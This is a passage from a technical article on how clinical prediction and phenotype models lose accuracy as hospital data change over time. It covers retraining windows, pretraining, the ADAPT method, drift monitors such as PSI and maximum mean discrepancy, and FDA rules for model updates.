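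A shorter window contains fewer patients, which makes estimates noisier. Suppose that 30% of patients with a certain code had a disease in each of 16 quarters, and that the share then falls to 20% in the 17th. With 100 such patients a quarter, an estimate from all 17 quarters gives 29.4%, which is more than nine points too high. An estimate from the latest quarter alone is right on average, with a standard error of four points. But with only four such patients a quarter, the standard error of the latest-quarter estimate is 20 points, and the 17-quarter estimate is usually closer to the truth.

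Experiments have given mixed results. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* used intensive care records from MIMIC-IV to train neural networks that predicted death, a long stay, sepsis and the need for a ventilator. When the networks were trained only on data from 2008–2010, their AUROC for sepsis fell by up to 0.090 by 2017–2019. Extending the training data to 2016 recovered up to 0.049, depending on the outcome. Networks trained only on data from 2017–2019 scored up to 0.071 higher despite having fewer than half as many patients, although they sometimes had no advantage in predicting death or ventilation.

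Older data improved models of suicide attempts, which are rarer. At Mass General Brigham in Boston, *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* compared models trained on all years up to the current one with models trained on the current year alone. On other patients from the current year, the average AUROC was 0.800 for the models trained on all years and 0.763 for those trained on the current year.

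A hospital can also train a model on old data and then update it with new data. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, with a model that predicts death in hospital at seven Toronto hospitals. The model was first trained on records from 2010 to 2018. Updating it with the latest 60 days of data worked best, and longer periods made the model worse. Because of the earlier training, this result does not mean that 60 days of data are enough to build a model from scratch.

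For phenotype classifiers, labelled charts are usually too scarce to discard the older ones. An analyst could keep weights estimated from all years and use only the newest charts for recalibration. That would correct for a change in prevalence, but not for a change in the meaning of a code or drug, which would need a new weight. Retraining on recent records also builds any effects the model has had on care into the new version, as with sepsis alerts.

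### Training for years that have not happened yet

Ordinary training minimizes the average error over all past patients. A model can achieve a low average error while relying on patterns that hold only in some years. Machine learning researchers have developed methods to discourage this, mostly for images, and *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* tested several of them on the four intensive care outcomes.

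Some of these methods train the network to compress each record into a list of numbers and keep those numbers similar across periods, for example by matching their averages and correlations. Another trains the network to produce numbers from which the same final formula predicts the outcome equally well in every period. GroupDRO gives more weight to the period with the largest errors. The networks were trained on records from 2008–2016 and tested on patients from 2017–2019. Some versions also used between 100 and 1,500 of the new patients' records, without their outcomes.

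None of these methods reliably produced better models than ordinary training on the same years. Some models were slightly better and others slightly worse. The team chose how strongly to apply each method based on its performance on held-out patients, and the best setting was usually so weak that it hardly affected training. Stronger settings did not help either.

Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) reached a similar conclusion in *Wild-Time*, which tested a wider range of methods, 13 in all, on five datasets. One dataset was MIMIC-IV, where models trained on data from 2008–2013 predicted deaths and readmissions in later years. Across the datasets, methods for learning stable patterns or for learning continually from new data did not substantially improve on ordinary training.

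One reason may be that making records from different years look alike, like reweighting old patients to resemble new ones, corrects covariate shift but not concept shift. Newer methods can have the same limit. *Exploring Accurate and Transparent Domain Adaptation in Predictive Healthcare* (Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports better predictions than earlier methods on two sets of health records, but its method assumes that a given record implies the same chance of the outcome in the old and new data. Unlike these methods, grouping local item codes into clinical concepts, which worked well at Beth Israel Deaconess, relied on clinicians' knowledge of which codes meant the same thing.

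### Pretraining on patient histories

Pretraining lets a model learn from many patients' records before it is given any labels. In *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift* (2023), Guo, Steinberg and colleagues trained a neural network to go through Stanford patients' records one day at a time and predict the next day's diagnosis, drug, laboratory and procedure codes. Those codes were already in the records, so no one had to label anything. The network summarised each patient's history in 800 numbers. The researchers then froze the network and fitted a logistic regression to those numbers for each of four outcomes. For comparison, they also fitted logistic regression directly to the codes in each patient's record.

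Both versions were trained on data from 2009–2012. For outcomes where AUROC clearly fell, the average loss after five to nine years was 3% with pretraining and 7% without it. For admission to intensive care, the losses by 2017–2021 were 3.3% with pretraining and 8.0% without it. For readmission within 30 days, the pretrained version lost more than the simpler one (7.3% compared with 4.4%). Calibration results were mixed, so a hospital would still have to check the predicted probabilities.

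The pretrained network's performance may decline more slowly because the network learns which codes occur together. If doctors begin to use one code less often, related codes can still give the patient similar values for the 800 numbers. The network also learned each code together with its broader categories, so H61.23 (earwax blocking both ears) also counted as H61.2 and H61. Guo and colleagues found that larger pretraining sets gave better results in later years. But the largest set included patients up to 2019 and the smallest only up to 2012, so part of that gain probably came from newer data.

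Using a more powerful neural network does not by itself stop a model from losing accuracy over time. *Validation of risk prediction models applied to longitudinal electronic health record data* (Li, Salimi-Khorshidi and colleagues, 2022) used the records of 1.1 million patients in England to predict the five-year risk of heart failure, stroke and coronary heart disease. It compared BEHRT, a neural network that reads a patient's history in order, with random forests and three established risk scores fitted to the same population. All the models were trained on patients from 2000 or earlier and became less accurate over the following decade. BEHRT remained the most accurate throughout, though it and the random forests lost more accuracy than the established scores did.

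Results were similar for British heart surgery over a shorter period. In *Performance Drift in Machine Learning Models for Cardiac Surgery Risk Prediction*, Dong, Sinha and colleagues (2024) trained five kinds of model on operations from 2012 to 2016 and tested them, along with an updated EuroSCORE, on operations from 2017 to 2019. Every model's performance declined on at least three of five measures.

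Li and colleagues also simulated yearly updates, with which AUROC varied by less than 2% over time but calibration hardly improved. They conclude that updating can correct for changed relationships between inputs and outcomes but not for a changed rate of disease. Another possible explanation is that their labels were delayed. A five-year outcome takes five years to observe, so the model for 2005 could train only on patients from before 2000. With up-to-date labels, an analyst could have corrected for the new rate by changing the intercept. Labels for phenotype classifiers need not be delayed in this way, because a chart reviewer can decide now whether a patient currently has diabetes.

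The Stanford network used coded entries, so its results do not apply to language models that identify phenotypes from notes. A new coding system may affect a language model less, since doctors write "rheumatoid arthritis" in their notes whichever codes the hospital uses. However, the model is more vulnerable to changes in how doctors write, such as those caused by AI scribes. The company that hosts the model can also replace it with a new version, which could change a classifier's results even if the notes stay the same. To measure how performance changes over time, researchers would have to run one fixed version with one prompt on reviewed charts from each calendar year. The study of emergency calls in Valencia did only part of this, because its language model did not make the classifications.

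### How ADAPT prepares for future changes

The suicide study at Mass General Brigham was a test of a method called ADAPT. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* starts from the idea that future patients will probably resemble some mixture of past and present ones. The method has three steps:

1. Fit a separate logistic regression to each past year and to part of the current year's data. This gives one list of weights per year, β₁ to β_L for the past and β_Q for the current year.
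2. Form mixtures w₁β₁ + … + w_Lβ_L + w_Qβ_Q, where the shares w are never negative and add up to 1. Keep only the mixtures that predict well enough on the rest of the current year's data.
3. Treat every remaining mixture as a possible future. Choose the final weights so that the largest error across all these futures is as small as possible. A mathematical approximation reduces this search to a single calculation.

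The limit in step 2 sets how far the result can move from the current model. Loosening it protects against larger changes but makes the model somewhat less accurate today. The hospital needs only the weights from past years, so it does not have to share or even keep patient records from those years.

The models predicted whether patients with a mental health diagnosis would receive a code for a suicide attempt within a year. The table compares ADAPT with training on all years, training on the current year alone, and an older method called maximin, which is designed for the worst mixture, even an implausible one. The two middle columns show average results for models trained in different earlier years and tested on 2020. All the models were trained in Boston, including those tested at Duke.

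| Method | AUROC in the training year, Boston | AUROC in 2020, Boston | AUROC in 2020, Duke | Loss after 2 years, Boston | Loss after 8 years, Boston |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 0.815 | 0.881 | 0.800 | 2.6% | 7.7% |
| All years | 0.800 | 0.846 | 0.771 | 5.1% | 12.1% |
| Current year only | 0.763 | 0.829 | 0.758 | – | over 17% |
| Maximin | 0.730 | 0.808 | 0.730 | 3.5% | 5.2% |

Each loss is measured against a newly trained model, as a percentage of that model's AUROC above 0.5. A loss of 7.7% would lower an AUROC of 0.85 to about 0.82. Maximin lost the least over eight years, but it was the least accurate method at the start, so a low rate of decay is not a sufficient reason to choose a method.

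These results are better than those of the methods tested on MIMIC-IV, even though GroupDRO is also designed for a worst case. ADAPT used labelled patients from the current year to discard implausible futures, which may explain the difference. The outcomes, hospitals and types of model also differed, so only a test of both methods on the same data could show whether ADAPT performs better than GroupDRO.

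Because it relies on mixtures, ADAPT is better suited to changes that partly reverse or repeat than to trends that continue. Suppose a code had a weight of 1.0 before 2015 and has a weight of 0.4 today. Every mixture then gives it a weight between 0.4 and 1.0, so none would fit if the code kept losing meaning and its proper weight fell to 0.1. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* acknowledges that unprecedented events, such as a new pandemic, would need other measures.

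The outcome also came from diagnosis codes, whose definitions changed with the switch to ICD-10, so some of the measured ageing may come from changes in the labels. For a phenotype classifier based on chart review, ADAPT would need labelled charts from several periods. A research group that had kept its old classifiers' weights could reuse them, but would still have to review some current charts for steps 1 and 2.

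### Monitoring before outcomes are known

When labels are slow or expensive to obtain, a hospital can still monitor a model's input records and its predictions. *TRIAGE*, a 2026 guide to evaluating clinical AI, recommends monitoring both, testing periodically on newly labelled patients, and checking subgroups separately.

A common measure for a single input is the population stability index (PSI). An analyst divides the input into categories and calculates

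PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share),

where the sum runs over the categories. By convention, a value between 0.1 and 0.25 is a moderate change and anything higher is a large one. These limits suit common inputs better than rare ones. If the share of patients with a certain code doubles from 10% to 20%, the PSI is only 0.08. If it doubles from 1% to 2%, the PSI is 0.007. A monitor with the usual limits would miss both, although a classifier that relied on the code could be badly affected.

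Detecting changes in combinations of inputs requires other methods. One is to train a second model to tell old records from new ones. If nothing has changed, its AUROC will be about 0.5, no better than chance. In Perth, such a model had an AUROC of 0.70 for telling 2016–2017 records from later ones. Another way to compare whole records is to map yearly data, as in the map that showed two groups of years in MIMIC-IV.

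All these methods can detect covariate shift because they measure P(X). Monitoring a model's predictions adds no information about the true outcomes, since each prediction is calculated from X. If P(Y|X) changes while P(X) stays the same, none of these methods will detect the change.

For example, suppose that 500 of a hospital's 10,000 patients take a certain drug, and 400 of them have diabetes. A few years later, 500 patients are again on the drug, but doctors now prescribe it mainly for weight loss and only 200 have diabetes. The PPV of a classifier that flags everyone on the drug would have fallen from 80% to 40%, with no change in its inputs or in the number of patients flagged. In practice, a new use usually makes a drug more common, so the monitor would detect a change. But it still couldn't show whether more patients had diabetes or more people without diabetes were taking the drug.

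The British cardiovascular study may be a real example of this problem. All the models became less accurate, even though every input to the established scores except blood pressure and smoking had a PSI below 0.1. Li and colleagues suspect concept shift. Small changes in many inputs could also have contributed, and the PSI figures did not cover the thousands of codes that BEHRT used.

Drift alarms also often go off when the drift has done little harm. In Perth, the patient's main complaint was one of the most important inputs, and its PSI was above 0.25 in all but one quarter. An alarm set at this usual limit would have been on almost constantly from 2018, when the fixed and retrained models still performed similarly. It would not have shown that 2022 was much worse.

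### An alarm that triggers an update in Toronto

Subasri and colleagues tried to limit such false alarms by monitoring only changes that affect a model's predictions. They used the records of 143,049 patients on general medical wards and simulated daily monitoring from March 2019 to August 2020. Their model estimated each patient's risk of dying in hospital within two weeks. The procedure worked as follows:

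1. Run older records and those of the latest 14 days through a network trained on the older data, and keep only its outputs.
2. Compare the two sets of outputs with a measure called maximum mean discrepancy. It adds the average similarity between pairs of old outputs to that between pairs of new outputs, then subtracts twice the average similarity between old and new. The result is close to zero if the two sets have the same distribution.
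3. If a difference this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, update the mortality model with recent patients.

The method found no shift when it compared the pandemic as a whole with earlier years, but with 14-day windows it detected one in April 2020, during Ontario's first wave and lockdown. It also detected changes at one hospital when doctors began to order fewer D-dimer and BNP blood tests, which help to diagnose blood clots and heart failure. These shifts accompanied a 0.12 drop in AUROC for patients with respiratory diseases.

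When two hospitals switched in 2015 to a more sensitive test for troponin, the main blood marker of heart attacks, the method found no shift. The new test may have made little difference to predictions of death, but it could have greatly changed the results of a phenotype classifier that identifies heart attacks by a troponin cut-off. A hospital therefore cannot rely on one model's monitor to detect changes that affect another model using the same records.

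Updates triggered by an alarm worked better than updates at fixed intervals, consistent with Davis and colleagues' advice to respond to periods of rapid change. The size of the benefit is less clear. Subasri and colleagues report that, during the pandemic, updating raised AUROC by 0.44 compared with a fixed model. AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the fixed model would have scored at most 0.56, barely better than guessing. Yet their basic model scored between 0.75 and 0.87 in the main diagnostic groups on test data from 2019 and 2020. The 0.44 may be a misprint and is not a sound basis for estimating what a hospital would gain. The team also appears to have chosen the best settings, such as the 60-day window, using the same months for which it reported results, which would overstate how well the method works on new data.

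The alarm works without labels, but the update still requires knowing which patients died, which a hospital learns within two weeks. For a phenotype classifier, an alarm would more sensibly trigger a chart review than an automatic update. Reviewers would have to check the charts of some patients the classifier did not flag, so that they could measure sensitivity as well as PPV.

### Updates under US device rules

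In the United States, a model that counts as a medical device may need a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) after a significant change. Since December 2022, federal law has let manufacturers avoid this review by submitting a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes they intend to make, how they will develop and test them, and the risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, they can make those changes without a new application. For example, a plan might allow yearly retraining on the same inputs, provided that each new version meets fixed standards for sensitivity and calibration. That plan would not cover using the model for a different disease. Classifiers that researchers use only to select records for a study are generally not medical devices, so their owners can update them freely, but they need to record which version produced each list of patients.
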